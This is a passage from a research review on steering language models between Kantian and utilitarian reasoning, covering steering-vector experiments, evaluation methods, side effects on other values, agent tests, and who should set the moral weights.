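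The results are less clear for stronger edits. At the natural norm, average specificity was only 0.02 or 0.03 in all three models, but the equivalence test put only Llama below the margin and left the other two undetermined. At twice the natural norm, OLMo's pair reached 0.14, mainly because both vectors lowered the utilitarian score, the Kantian one more than the other, and answer quality fell. The other two pairs were undetermined at 0.05 and 0.06. The title's claim that the vectors are "interchangeable" is therefore well supported for weak edits. For strong ones, the evidence supports the more limited claim that the vectors separate the theories at most about a sixth as much as an instruction does.

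Moving the edit to another layer didn't help much. Xu and Sun tried settings at earlier and later layers, and only one, at layer 26 in Llama, reached the margin, with a specificity of 0.09. That result came from the Kantian vector alone, and the surrounding layers showed no such effect.

### Disagreement about the Kantian score

OLMo's unsteered answer about the teacher never mentions maxims, universal laws or treating people as ends, yet it scored 0.83 for Kantianism, which seems generous. Claude Opus 4.6 re-scored 720 answers per model with the same rubric, and its Kantian scores were 0.26 to 0.39 lower on average.

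The two evaluators also disagreed about which answers were more Kantian. Their Kantian scores correlated at 0.34 for Llama's answers, 0.23 for OLMo's and 0.22 for Qwen's, compared with 0.68, 0.63 and 0.43 for their utilitarian scores. Their agreement on the points for applying the Kantian standard was 0.02, −0.32 and −0.17, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Nearly nine in ten of the re-scored answers came from steered models. If these answers varied less than the prompted ones, the correlations would be lower, but that wouldn't explain why one evaluator scored so much lower than the other.

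The main conclusion is more reliable than the individual scores. Both evaluators found that prompting separated the theories and that the vectors they re-scored fell below the margin in every model. They disagreed on whether the vectors raised or lowered the utilitarian score in OLMo and Qwen, so the results support the finding that the two vectors act alike but don't establish the direction of their effect. No human scored any of the answers, which is a serious gap for a measure of Kantian reasoning. The rubric also doesn't score verdicts, so the results can't rule out that a vector changes the recommended act, which a 2026 study by Shi suggests is possible.

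### A shared part and a specific part

The similarity between matching Kantian and utilitarian vectors explains much of the result. Their cosine, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles, averaged 0.85 in OLMo and 0.90 in the other two models.

Any two vectors can be split into what they share and how they differ. Write v_K for the Kantian vector and v_U for the utilitarian one, and let

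s = (v_K + v_U)/2 and d = (v_K − v_U)/2,

so that v_K = s + d and v_U = s − d. In two dimensions, the vectors (0.975, 0.224) and (0.975, −0.224) both have length one and a cosine of 0.90. Their shared part is (0.975, 0) and their specific part is (0, 0.224). Adding three times the Kantian vector moves the hidden state 2.9 units in the shared direction and 0.67 toward Kantianism. Adding three times the utilitarian vector moves it the same 2.9 units in the shared direction and 0.67 the other way.

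For two vectors of length one, the specific part has length √((1 − cosine)/2). This is about 0.22 for a cosine of 0.90 and 0.27 for 0.85, or 5 to 8 percent of the squared length. As long as selectivity grows in proportion to the size of the edit, the pair's average specificity is about 0.22 to 0.27 times the selectivity of an equally large edit along d alone. If that edit had a selectivity of 0.20, the pair's average specificity would be only about 0.05.

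The position of the instruction affected the vector more than the choice of theory did. A Kantian vector resembled its utilitarian counterpart more than it resembled a Kantian vector built with the instruction on the other side of the dilemma. The cosine similarity between Kantian vectors with different instruction positions was between 0.70 and 0.84.

Xu and Sun interpret the shared part as a request to apply some framework. To check this, they measured the shift produced by an instruction to apply an unspecified ethical framework, and the shift produced by a filler paragraph as long as the theories' definitions but with no moral content. At every layer, the shared part was closer in direction to the instruction's shift than to the filler's. Instructions for virtue ethics and two contract-based theories produced similar shifts, and adding the filler vector changed neither score.

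The shared part may not be specific to ethics, however. An instruction to take an economic perspective and one to take a legal perspective also share a large component, which has a cosine of about 0.7 with the ethical one. "Answer from a stated perspective" might therefore describe the shared part better. The shared part also isn't neutral between the theories. Adding it alone moved answers toward Kantianism by a seventh to a third of the selectivity of prompting. Adding a random vector of the same size moved them by about a tenth, because disturbing the model lowers utilitarian scores more than Kantian ones. The shared part clearly exceeded the random vector's effect only in OLMo.

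### Steering along the difference

Steering along d alone, the difference between the two vectors, removes the shared part that may be causing the trouble. At its natural norm, d recovered about a tenth of prompting's selectivity, no better than a random direction with the same norm as the original vectors. Stronger edits recovered between a quarter and four tenths of prompting's selectivity before the answers lost too much coherence or accuracy. At eight times the natural norm, Llama and Qwen recovered just under half, but their text was unacceptably damaged, and OLMo wrote until it hit the length limit.

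This is the paper's most encouraging result for steering with vectors, but it depends on the evaluator. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the positive edits along this axis, which should push toward Kantianism, at or below zero. The partial recovery is only a promising lead until people score the answers.

An averaged direction might fail because it doesn't suit the dilemma at hand. Xu and Sun tested this by taking the difference between the model's states under the two instructions for the same dilemma, but this recovered no more than the averaged direction did. They also replaced the state of the prompt's last token, at every layer, with its state under the full instruction. The model then gave the next token the same probabilities as it would under the instruction, but by the end of the answer the selectivity was at most 2% of prompting's.

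They conclude that the instruction influences the answer through the token positions of its own words. After a model reads "judge each option by the duties I owe", its attention heads can draw information from that sentence at every later token. Editing only the last prompt token's state leaves those earlier positions unchanged, so the next few words may follow the theory while the rest of the answer relies on the neutral prompt. This explanation fits the evidence and suggests that a successful edit would have to supply something like the instruction at many positions.

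### The comparison with tone

Xu and Sun also applied the test to vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, because a test that every vector failed would be of little use. The two tone vectors have a cosine similarity of only 0.2 to 0.5. Each moved answers toward its own tone, and at twice the natural norm the pair exceeded the margin in all three models according to both evaluators. Its effect was 25% to 40% as large as that of tone instructions.

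The contrast with the moral theories is smaller when the vectors are built the same way. Xu and Sun built the tone vectors from instructions that only named the tone, but built most of the framework vectors from full definitions. They also tested framework vectors built from names, but only at the natural norm. The table gives the average specificity of each pair.

| Vectors | Llama | OLMo | Qwen |
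|---|---|---|---|
| Frameworks, from names, natural norm | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Tones, from names, natural norm | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Frameworks, from definitions, twice the norm | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Tones, from names, twice the norm | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

In the first two rows, the tone vectors outperform the framework vectors by 0.02 to 0.05. The difference is clear only at twice the norm, where nobody has tested the framework vectors built from names. Testing them there would take little compute and make the comparison fairer. In OLMo, the two kinds of vector act differently even at the natural norm. Both framework vectors lower the utilitarian score, while each tone vector moves answers toward its own tone.

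Optimism and pessimism are also opposites, so an answer that becomes more optimistic will usually become less pessimistic. But utilitarians and Kantians agree about many cases, and one sentence about honesty and harm can count toward both scores. The tone comparison shows that the test can detect a working vector, but theories that share many reasons may be harder to separate by any method.

### Whether models represent the theories separately

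Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) argue in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* that models represent more about ethics than good and bad. If the directions for two theories mostly overlap, a model might represent only good and bad. Xu and colleagues used the ETHICS dataset to train linear probes for deontology, utilitarianism, virtue, justice and common-sense morality in six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, then applied each probe to the questions for the other four.

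In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe trained on deontology questions was right on 67 percent of the virtue questions, but a probe trained on common-sense questions was right on only 51 percent of the justice questions, where guessing would give 50. Xu and colleagues took this uneven pattern as evidence that models keep the frameworks distinct. If a model had only one dimension for good and bad, a probe trained on one kind of question should do about equally well on all the others.

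Their later checks weaken that reading. When they reworded the questions without changing the meaning, the probes' predictions correlated only weakly with those for the original questions, so the probes depend partly on the wording of ETHICS. Uneven transfer might therefore show only that some parts of the dataset are worded alike. Steering with the probes' directions changed whether the model preferred option A or option B, but it didn't make the model's ethical judgments more accurate.

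That last finding is another reason to swap the letters in Yuan and colleagues' question about principles A (rights and duties) and B (welfare). The same fault may not affect their directions, because those came from gated runs, not probes.

*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* examines six moral systems in 13 open models and reports an arrangement between full separation and a single good-bad axis. Each system has its own direction within a small shared subspace, which the abstract links to endorsement, or how far the model approves of something. The directions are distinguishable, but one can replace another in an intervention, and this works better for some target systems than for others. Pretrained models already have this subspace, and supervised fine-tuning reshapes it more than later preference training does. Xu and Sun attribute very similar findings,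 for eleven models, to a 2026 workshop paper by Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan, which may be a version of the same study.

This helps reconcile the probe results with the steering test. A probe can distinguish two directions even if adding either one to the hidden states produces nearly the same behaviour, so success at reading a theory from a model is weak evidence that you can steer with it. The substitutions are also a reason for caution about calibrated steering. According to Xu and Sun, the directions in the workshop paper came from contrasts between frameworks, and subtracting one theory from another doesn't guarantee a direction unique to the theory you want.

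### Comparing the two experiments of 2026

Yuan and colleagues report that the utilitarian share of their models' answers follows the requested weight, while Xu and Sun report that vectors for rival theories have nearly the same effect as each other. The two experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | Yuan and colleagues | Xu and Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B, Yi-1.5-6B | Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B, Qwen3.5-9B |
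| Source of the directions | Runs with one branch gated | Instructions in the prompt |
| Where the edit applies | 17 to 25 layers | Usually one layer |
| Size of the edit | Recalculated for every token | Fixed in advance |
| Main score | Which theory the answer names | How far the reasons apply each theory |

Xu and Sun tested a between-framework direction computed as the average difference between prompted states. They report that adding a fixed amount of it at one layer recovers about a tenth of prompting's selectivity at one site. They call it the direction "that calibrated moral steering extracts," which overstates what they tested. They didn't use that method's gated runs, its way of picking directions by comparing how widely the two sets of states vary, or its formula for the size of the edit. The result therefore doesn't show that the full calibrated method would fail their test.

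One baseline in Yuan and colleagues' paper is closer to Xu and Sun's method because it edits a single layer with directions taken from prompts. On Llama-2, it raised the utilitarian share from 15 percent at αU = 0 to 84 percent at αU = 1. A simple edit at one layer can therefore greatly change which theory a model names, while a roughly similar edit hardly changes the reasons Xu and Sun's models give. The two papers also differ in their models and the size of their edits, but this contrast makes the choice of score a likely cause of their disagreement.

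If so, both results can be correct, because the calibrated edit would control which framework the model names but leave its reasons mostly mixed. Yuan and colleagues' human readers usually found that the justification matched the named framework, but a mixed justification can match either one. OLMo's answer about the teacher appeals to honesty and to the harm done to an innocent student, so it could follow "From a deontological perspective" or "From a utilitarian perspective" equally well. The best evidence that the edit changes more than the name is still the results on the question about principles A and B, which contains no case to reason about.

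On current evidence, a developer can use the calibrated method to control which theory a model invokes. Nobody has yet shown that the method controls how much welfare and duty count in the model's reasoning, and the failure of simpler vectors is a good reason to doubt that it does until someone shows it.

### An experiment that would decide

The quickest check is to add Xu and Sun's existing vectors to their three models, require each answer to begin "From a", and record the probabilities of the two theories' names. If the vectors strongly change these probabilities but not the reasons, the disagreement comes mainly from the scores. If they change neither, the cause is the models or the editing method.

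The decisive experiment would apply the competing-target test to the full calibrated method. Llama-2-7B is a sensible first choice because calibration worked best on it and the search for branch points already fits its attention heads, whereas Llama-3.1-8B groups its heads differently. The researcher would first check that instructions separate the two scores on this older model. The model would then write one paragraph of advice at αU = 0.9 and another at αU = 0.1, with no required opening and no theory named. Human raters who don't know which setting produced each answer would score it for both theories.

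Suppose the utilitarian score is 0.70 at the high setting and 0.25 at the low one, while the Kantian score is 0.20 and 0.65 at the same settings. Average specificity is then (0.45 + 0.45)/2 = 0.45, and the edit delivers a good part of each theory. If both scores instead stay near 0.50 and specificity is 0.02, the edit delivers almost nothing of either theory beyond its name. Eight dilemmas would probably be too few for human raters, who disagree with one another, so the study should use at least the 32 that Xu and Sun eventually used.

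A run at αU = 0.5 would also show whether each paragraph weighs welfare against duty, or whether half the paragraphs are utilitarian and half Kantian. The published calibration can't distinguish these outcomes. Only the first would give a user who wants balanced advice what they asked for.

Xu and Sun's paper is at most a week old, and a brief search of preprints by topic found no reply to it or replication of either experiment.

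## Checking verdicts, consistency and side effects

A control that passes the competing-target test changes an answer's reasons in the right direction, but the advice may still be the same at every weight. In the Saturday dilemma, if the shelter badly needs the user, an answer at αU = 0.9 might use utilitarian reasons to support the verdict a deontologist would give. Testers therefore have to record each answer's recommendation as well as its reasoning.

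### A direction that moved verdicts

Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, found a direction in the hidden states that changes verdicts, though perhaps not in the way a user would want. Shi took scenarios from three collections of moral judgments and paired them with two kinds of question. Rule-framed questions state a norm and ask whether the act is acceptable given that norm. Consequence-framed questions ask whether the act is acceptable "considering the outcomes and effects on those involved". For each kind, the correct answer was "acceptable" in half of the examples and "unacceptable" in the other half, so Shi could train one linear probe to separate the two kinds of question and another to separate the two answers. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the two probes' directions were almost unrelated, with a correlation below 0.04 in each model.

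Adding the first direction to Qwen2.5-7B's hidden state raised the log-odds of approval by 2.0 on rule-framed questions about acceptable acts, which would raise a 10 percent chance of approval to 46 percent. Two random directions, added at a slightly lower strength, had less than half the effect.

However, the same edit raised approval for all four combinations of question and correct answer. A user who wants consequences to count for more doesn't want a model that approves of everything more readily. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* similarly reports that moral steering changes how far a model endorses things about as much as it changes which framework the model emphasises.

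Shi argues that the direction does more than raise approval, citing ten hand-written pairs in which the two questions about a scenario have opposite correct answers. Steering raised the number of correct rule-framed answers from four to seven and changed none of the consequence-framed ones, eight of which were already correct. But Shi grants that the model may have been too confident in its consequence-framed answers for any push to change them. A general push toward approval could then produce the same pattern. The three changes could also be due to chance. If each were as likely to be a mistake as a correction, all three would go the same way one time in four.

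The direction transferred poorly to new wording. On 32 items with new phrasings, the probe identified the kind of question correctly 59 percent of the time, while a hand-written keyword detector was right 75 percent of the time. On neutral prompts, a model's position along the direction didn't predict whether it would reason from rules or from consequences. Shi claims only that the models respond to how someone frames a question, and avoids calling the two framings deontological and utilitarian.

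A tester can guard against a general push toward approval by asking about both acts. If the shelter badly needs help, the answers should follow this pattern.

| Question | Pure utilitarian | Pure deontologist | Model that only approves more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it acceptable to go to the shelter? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Is it acceptable to keep the promise? | No | Yes | Yes |

### Sweeping the weight from 0 to 1

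Tests at the pure settings cover only the ends of the range. If the designer uses expected choiceworthiness as the decision rule, then under the original Saturday scores the advice should change from keeping the promise (A) to splitting the day (C) at αU = 0.364, and from C to going to the shelter (B) at 0.667. To check this, the tester runs the dilemma at values of αU from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, collects perhaps 20 answers at each, and records the most common recommendation. It should change between 0.35 and 0.40, and again between 0.65 and 0.70.

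The tester then changes how much good the user could do at the shelter, for example by changing the number of residents who would go without a meal, and repeats the sweep.

| Good done at the shelter | A changes to C at | C changes to B at |
|---|---|---|
| Half the original | 0.533 | 0.800 |
| Original | 0.364 | 0.667 |
| Double | 0.222 | 0.500 |

A model could miss all six numbers and still weigh the theories consistently, because it may use a different exchange rate between welfare and duty. A fairer test uses the odds αU/αD at which its choice changes. If you multiply the deontological scores by r and the shelter's good by k, the first change comes at odds of 4r/(7k) and the second at 2r/k. Doubling the shelter's good should therefore halve the odds at both changes, whatever the exchange rate. This holds for any set of scores, so the tester doesn't need to know how good a compromise the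 model thinks option C is.

With the scores used here, the odds at the second switch should also be 3.5 times the odds at the first. A model that switches at 0.53 and 0.80 has odds of about 1.1 and 4, which fits an exchange rate of r = 2. If it switches at 0.45 and 0.55, the odds are 0.82 and 1.22, a ratio of only 1.5. No exchange rate can produce that ratio, so either the model scores option C differently or it isn't applying the weighted sum.

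The sweep also needs cases where the theories agree. If the friend has nobody else and the shelter has volunteers to spare, the advice should be A at every weight. If the advice changes, the control affects something besides the balance between the theories.

Testing at one level of stakes is not enough, because a model's own leanings can depend on the stakes. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) examined over 600 trolley problems, in which saving some people means letting others die. Advanced models gave more deontological reasons when the two sides were balanced and more consequentialist ones when they were not. A control calibrated on balanced cases may therefore overshoot on unbalanced ones.

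These predictions apply only to expected choiceworthiness. If the weight instead means a share of answers, the tester should compare the requested weight with how often B appears.

### Rewording the same case

A control that passes the sweep on one description of the dilemma may fail on another. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, measured how much the description matters for 22 unsteered models. They took 302 dilemmas in which one of two acts breaks a moral rule and had GPT-4o write variations that spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced a stranger with someone close, such as a family member. The available acts and the main outcomes stayed the same.

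Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that strongly favoured the rule at the start shifted about as much as the others. On average, the models reacted most to explicit benefits. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, close relationships had the largest effect, at 12 points, and explicit benefits the smallest, at 8.

Whether such a shift counts as an error depends partly on the weight. At αU = 1 it shouldn't matter much whether the shelter's residents include the user's cousin, but an agent-centred deontologist may think it matters a great deal. Vivid wording is a cleaner test because neither theory gives weight to how vividly a case is described. The tester can state in both versions that twelve residents will miss a meal, and add in one that they are crying with hunger. If the weight at which the verdict changes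 from C to B falls from 0.667 to 0.55, the vivid wording has had the same effect as adding about 0.12 to the user's requested weight. Some of that shift may be legitimate if the added words tell the model how badly the residents suffer, so both versions should also state how badly they suffer.

Sauter and Schirmer also reduced the shifts by steering. In Llama-3.1-8B, subtracting a vector for each kind of variation cancelled or reversed the shift on 32 held-out dilemmas. Combining this with framework weights would be risky, since a vector that makes a model ignore stated benefits might remove the sensitivity to benefits that a utilitarian setting needs.

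Other rewordings are also worth checking. *Decoded but Unused* (2026) notes that a chat model's verdict can change when someone describes the same act sympathetically. *Do No Harm*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Llama's answers shifted when the dilemmas asked about failing to act. A tester can ask whether the user may go to the shelter, and then whether she may fail to turn up at her friend's house.

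Users also argue back. According to *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, fewer than one in five reasoning sequences stayed with one framework throughout, and unstable sequences were 1.29 times as susceptible to persuasive attacks. A useful test is to reply to the advice with "Are you sure? I think that's wrong", which adds no facts, and see whether the recommendation changes.

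### Changing the language

A weight calibrated in English may have a different effect in another language. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) compared English and Chinese using 847 dilemmas from Reddit and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese benchmark. They varied the language of the dilemma and the language of the model's written reasoning separately, so that a model might read a case in English and reason about it in Chinese. In the nine models that could do this, changing the reasoning language shifted judgments by an average of 7.2 percentage points, and changing the dilemma's language by 3.5. One model, judging in English, condemned wealthy parents who demanded a paternity test before helping their son's pregnant girlfriend, but it supported them when judging in Chinese.

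A small change in the average can hide many individual reversals. If ten verdicts in 100 change from "wrong" to "acceptable" and eight change the other way, the share judged "acceptable" rises by only two points, even though 18 verdicts have changed. Testers should therefore compare answers case by case.

In *MET*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to following a user's values. Models read a description of a character's values and judged whether that character would find an act acceptable. On a 100-point accuracy measure, Qwen3-8B scored 68.6 in English, Chinese and Spanish, but 52.8 in Korean, Hindi and Malay. Training on the model's own successful reasoning raised the scores to 71.8 and 56.2, which left the gap almost unchanged. The researchers adapted details such as company names to each culture, so differences between the dilemmas may explain some of the gap. Even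 so, a developer who has tested a control only in English has little reason to expect it to work equally well in Malay.

Plain translation is better than adaptation for a steering test because the facts have to stay fixed. The tester translates the Saturday dilemma, repeats the sweep with the model reasoning in each language, and compares the switching points. A speaker of each language should check that its word for "promise" is as strong as the English one.

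### Effects on other values

A user who changes the weights is also asking for some changes in the model's other values. Someone who raises αU should expect the model to show more concern for distant strangers, but not to change its political views or gain a new respect for authority.

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in 14 models. They used moral foundations theory, which sorts people's moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They built a vector pointing from authority toward care, then measured its effect on the models' answers to a questionnaire about general values and one question about political ideology. According to psychological research, a push toward care should raise the importance of benevolence and concern for all people, lower the importance of tradition and conformity,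 and make the answers more liberal.

The values moved in the predicted direction in 64 of 84 measurements, or 76 percent. This count somewhat overstates the evidence, because two of the six measures for each model are summaries that overlap with the others. The detailed results also don't support the main text's claim that steering shifted political ideology as predicted. Only four models became more liberal, while six moved the other way and four hardly moved. The effects were also small. Over the full range of steering strengths, the largest predicted shift in ideology was about 0.27 points on a seven-point scale, and the largest shift in any other value was about half a point on a six-point scale. These results give testers good reason to measure other values, but little basis for predicting how a model's politics will change.

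In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) asked whether raising one value also raises compatible values and suppresses opposed ones. They used Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as benevolence and universalism, support each other, while opposite values, such as self-direction and conformity, conflict. They built a vector for each of 20 values, steered toward one value at a time, and measured the effect on the other 19.

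The result depended on how they built the vectors. Methods that compare a model's hidden states on contrasting answers produced vectors whose similarities partly matched the circle, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.51 in Qwen3.5-9B's base version. Steering with these vectors also affected related values roughly as the theory predicts. Methods that search for the vector that best produces the desired answers raised the target value about as well, but the similarities between their vectors had correlations of only 0.03 to 0.12 with the circle, and their effects on other values followed no clear pattern. On this evidence, the methods that compare hidden states seem the better choice for a developer who cares about side effects.

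The published measures show that compatible values gained more than opposed ones, but not that steering suppressed the opposed ones. Before measuring the pattern, Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted each vector's average effect and each value's average response. Suppose that steering toward benevolence raises universalism by 8 points and power by 2, and that the average gain is 5. After the subtraction, universalism scores +3 and power −3, even though power rose. The main comparison of effects across values also used base models, whereas most users talk to instruction-tuned ones. In the instruction-tuned Qwen, the match with the circle was weaker for every method, falling from 0.46 to 0.24 for the ordinary averaged difference.

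Neither study steered toward utilitarianism or deontology, so testers will have to choose which values to watch. Deference to authority is an obvious candidate for the deontological setting, because a model might confuse duty with obedience. In the Saturday dilemma, the shelter's manager asked the user to come in. If lowering αU makes the model more likely to recommend B because "your manager needs you", the control has probably increased the weight the model gives to obedience as well as to duty.

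### Fluency and factual accuracy

Strong steering can make a model worse at other tasks. Yu and colleagues tested 11 of their models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. When the steering vector's length was at most a fifth of the hidden state's usual length, no model's score fell by more than 2.3 percentage points. At two fifths, the largest drop was 5.2 points. One of the apparently stable models, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, scored 26 percent before steering, and guessing gives 25, so its score had little room to fall. Sauter and Schirmer's steering lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores by 1 to 3 points on tests of knowledge, language and ethics.

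Yu and colleagues edited only the last token of the prompt and read the probabilities of the answer letters, so they did not measure fluency. A model that picks the right letter after one edit could still produce rambling text when the edit is repeated at every token. Yuan and colleagues designed their calibrated edit to preserve general competence, but its formula makes the balance between the two directions more extreme as the requested weight approaches 0 or 1. Testers should therefore measure quality at weights such as 0.05 and 0.95 as well as in the middle of the range.

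General exams also don't detect whether a model changes the facts to suit the theory, an error that matters more for moral advice. At αU = 0.9, a model might justify going to the shelter by claiming the friend has plenty of help, when the user said she has none. After each answer, the tester can ask the model how many people are helping the friend and what the user promised, and check that the replies are the same at every weight.

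### From advice to action

An agent is a model that acts through other software, for example by sending emails or booking travel. A weight that changes a model's recommendations may not change its actions as an agent with access to the user's calendar and inbox.

*Echoes of Deeds* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) found that a character's irrelevant past deeds systematically altered the choices a model made as that character, which is a reason for concern. In one example, the model plays Alex, who has received €30 by mistake and can return all of it, half or none. The model first reads about something unrelated that Alex once did, which may be good, bad or neutral. The study combined 120 sets of such histories with 120 decisions. A steering vector built from the histories moved choices in both directions, and more strongly than the histories themselves did.

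These models chose among labelled options and used no tools, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about agents. But an agent usually has a record of what it has already done. If that record shifts its choices, an agent that has just declined three invitations for the user might treat Saturday's promise differently from one that has just accepted three, even with the same αU.

A direct test would give the agent a simulated inbox containing the friend's request, the user's promise and the manager's message, and ask it to sort out Saturday. The tester would vary the weight, record whom the agent turns down, and check whether its choice switches at the same weights as its advice. Longer tasks need a stricter standard because each step is another chance to lapse. If an agent follows the setting on 98 percent of its steps and its errors are independent, it will complete a 20-step task without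 a lapse only about 67 percent of the time.

### The checks in order

The tester should choose the numerical limits before looking at any results, and allow for variation between repeated runs at the same setting. The order of the steps matters because a failure at an early step makes later results hard to interpret.

1. **Framework.** The control fails if the rival theory's setting raises the requested theory's score about as much as its own setting does.
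2. **Agreed cases.** It fails if the advice changes with the weight when both theories recommend the same act.
3. **Approval.** It fails if one setting makes the model approve of both conflicting acts more often.
4. **Verdict sweep.** It fails if the recommendation never changes, changes back as αU rises, or changes at odds that don't roughly halve when the good at stake doubles.
5. **Wording and language.** It fails if vivid adjectives, a translation or an empty objection moves a switching point by more than the smallest step the user can set.
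6. **Other values.** It fails if deference to authority, political views or other unrequested values move further than they do under a plain instruction to follow the same theory.
7. **Quality.** It fails if accuracy or fluency drops beyond the limit at any weight on offer, or if the model misreports the facts of the case.
8. **Actions.** It fails if an agent's choices switch at clearly different weights from the model's advice, or if an irrelevant history moves them.

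## Whose weights should be used

A control can pass all these checks and still use the wrong person's weights. In the examples so far, the user has set αU herself, but the company that sells her the assistant, the developer that trained the model, the friend waiting to move house and the public could each claim a say in it. Lawyers and philosophers had much of this argument about self-driving cars in 2017.

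### The knob in the self-driving car

*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) describes a self-driving car with a dial that sets whose life the car prioritizes when someone is bound to be hurt. The car puts other people's lives first in the altruist position and the passenger's life first in the egoist position, and it treats them equally in the middle. A continuous version gives the passenger's life a weight x and a third party's life a weight 1 − x. As with αU, one number fixes both weights, but here the weights apply to people rather than theories.

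Suppose the passenger sets x to 0.6. Swerving has a 0.5 chance of killing her, and driving on has a 0.9 chance of killing a pedestrian. The weighted risk is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for swerving and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for driving on, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's chance of dying were 0.7, the weighted risk of driving on would be 0.28 and the car would drive on. With the impartial setting, x = 0.5, the car would swerve in both cases.

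Contissa and colleagues give practical and legal reasons for letting the passenger set the dial. If the law made every car impartial, many people might refuse to ride in one and lose the safety benefits. If manufacturers chose the setting, they would favour the passenger, who is their customer. The law also sometimes excuses people who harm others to save their own lives. A passenger who had set the dial could use that defence in some accidents, but a programmer, who is in no danger, often couldn't.

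Gogoll and Müller (2017) argued for one mandatory setting that minimises the risk of harm in traffic. They thought this would be in everyone's own interest, even though a car might sometimes sacrifice its passenger. To see why, suppose that each accident involves one passenger and two pedestrians, and that the car must kill either the passenger or both pedestrians. If you are equally likely to be any of the three, your chance of dying in such an accident is one in three when the car minimises deaths and two in three when it protects its passenger.

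| Your own car | Everyone else's car is impartial | Everyone else's car is egoist |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 1/3 | 1 |
| Egoist | 0 | 2/3 |

Whatever other people choose, you are safer with an egoist car. But if everyone chooses one, everyone's risk is 2/3, twice what it would be if all the cars were impartial. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a mandatory setting solves it. Surveys that Contissa and colleagues cite suggest that people are tempted to choose this way. Most participants wanted other people to ride in cars that minimise deaths, but preferred to ride in one that protected its passengers, and disapproved of a law requiring cars to minimise deaths.

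The two sides are closer than this suggests, because even the main proposal for user choice limits it to cases where the user's own life is at stake, and accepts that the law may restrict it further. When a car must hit either several pedestrians or one passer-by and its passenger is safe, Contissa and colleagues say the dial should have no effect and the car should kill as few people as possible. They also doubt that every setting would be legal. At x = 0.95, for example, the car would drive on and certainly kill a pedestrian to spare its passenger a 10 percent risk. They leave each legal system to decide how much selfishness to allow, and think a manufacturer whose dial permits an illegal choice should share the liability.

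A later paper, *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings* (2022), argues for a hybrid of personal and mandatory settings. Another, *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, rejects both and argues that cars should have no ethics setting.

Framework weights don't create the same dilemma, because neither theory favours the user. A utilitarian setting counts her welfare no more than a stranger's, and a deontological one requires her to keep promises she may regret. But she may be tempted to change the weight from case to case to get the answer she wants. If she would rather spend Saturday with her friend, she can lower αU until the model's advice is to keep her promise, then raise it the next time a promise is inconvenient. If she wants advice rather than an excuse, the program could keep her weight fixed by default and show her when she has changed it.

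### Advice and harm to others

The most natural limit on user choice is John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which people may act as they wish unless this would harm somebody else. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) uses it as an example of a rule that combines personal direction with a fixed constraint. If a user asks whether to leave a well-paid job for one that helps more people, and nobody depends on her income, any harm from the answer would fall mostly on her, so her own weights seem the right ones to use.

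Most moral questions affect people other than the user. In the Saturday example, somebody loses out whatever she does. If any loss to another person were enough to override her weights, she could hardly ever set them. A better test is whether she would be entitled to make the choice without a model. She is entitled to decide how to spend her Saturday, including whether to break a promise and apologise for it. A surgeon isn't entitled to take one patient's organs to save five others, so setting αU = 1 shouldn't get him help planning it. He may still ask what a strict utilitarian would say about such a case, because answering that harms nobody.

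It also matters whether the model advises or acts. A user can reject advice after reading it, but if an agent has already written to the friend to cancel, the user can only object afterwards. The friend also hasn't agreed to the user's weights or to the use of an agent. An agent should therefore have narrower limits than an adviser, or at least ask before breaking a commitment to somebody else.

*The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more general arrangement with three tiers. The law sets the outer limits, for example by banning material that incites genocide. Within the law, each organisation sets its own limits, so one company might allow far-left or far-right jokes and another might not. Users can personalise whatever remains, and no lower tier can override a higher one. For most questions, framework weights would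 belong in the user tier. The proposal doesn't determine where an organisation's limits should lie, and the candidates disagree most about this.

### What each candidate can say

The best argument for using the user's own weights is that the decision is hers and she has to live with it. Kirk and colleagues add that developers have usually aligned models using feedback from fewer than 100 people, so a common default is not a neutral starting point. The models that Yuan and colleagues tested leaned toward utilitarianism even without steering, so refusing to let users set a weight leaves them with one that nobody chose. But a user's weights can be mistaken, and the mistake may harm other people. They can also result from a bad mood or a careless answer to a questionnaire. These seem like reasons to limit users' control over the weights rather than to give that control to somebody else.

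A company that deploys a model often knows more about the setting than the user or the developer does. A hospital's assistant should respect patients' rights to information whatever a particular doctor thinks of utilitarianism, because the hospital must follow professional rules and is accountable for breaches. But companies also want to keep their customers. Contissa and colleagues expected carmakers to protect the passenger for this reason, and a company selling moral advice has a similar reason to tell users what they want to hear. A company's claim to set the weights is strongest where the duties of its own profession apply, and weak for a private question such as one about a friend's house move.

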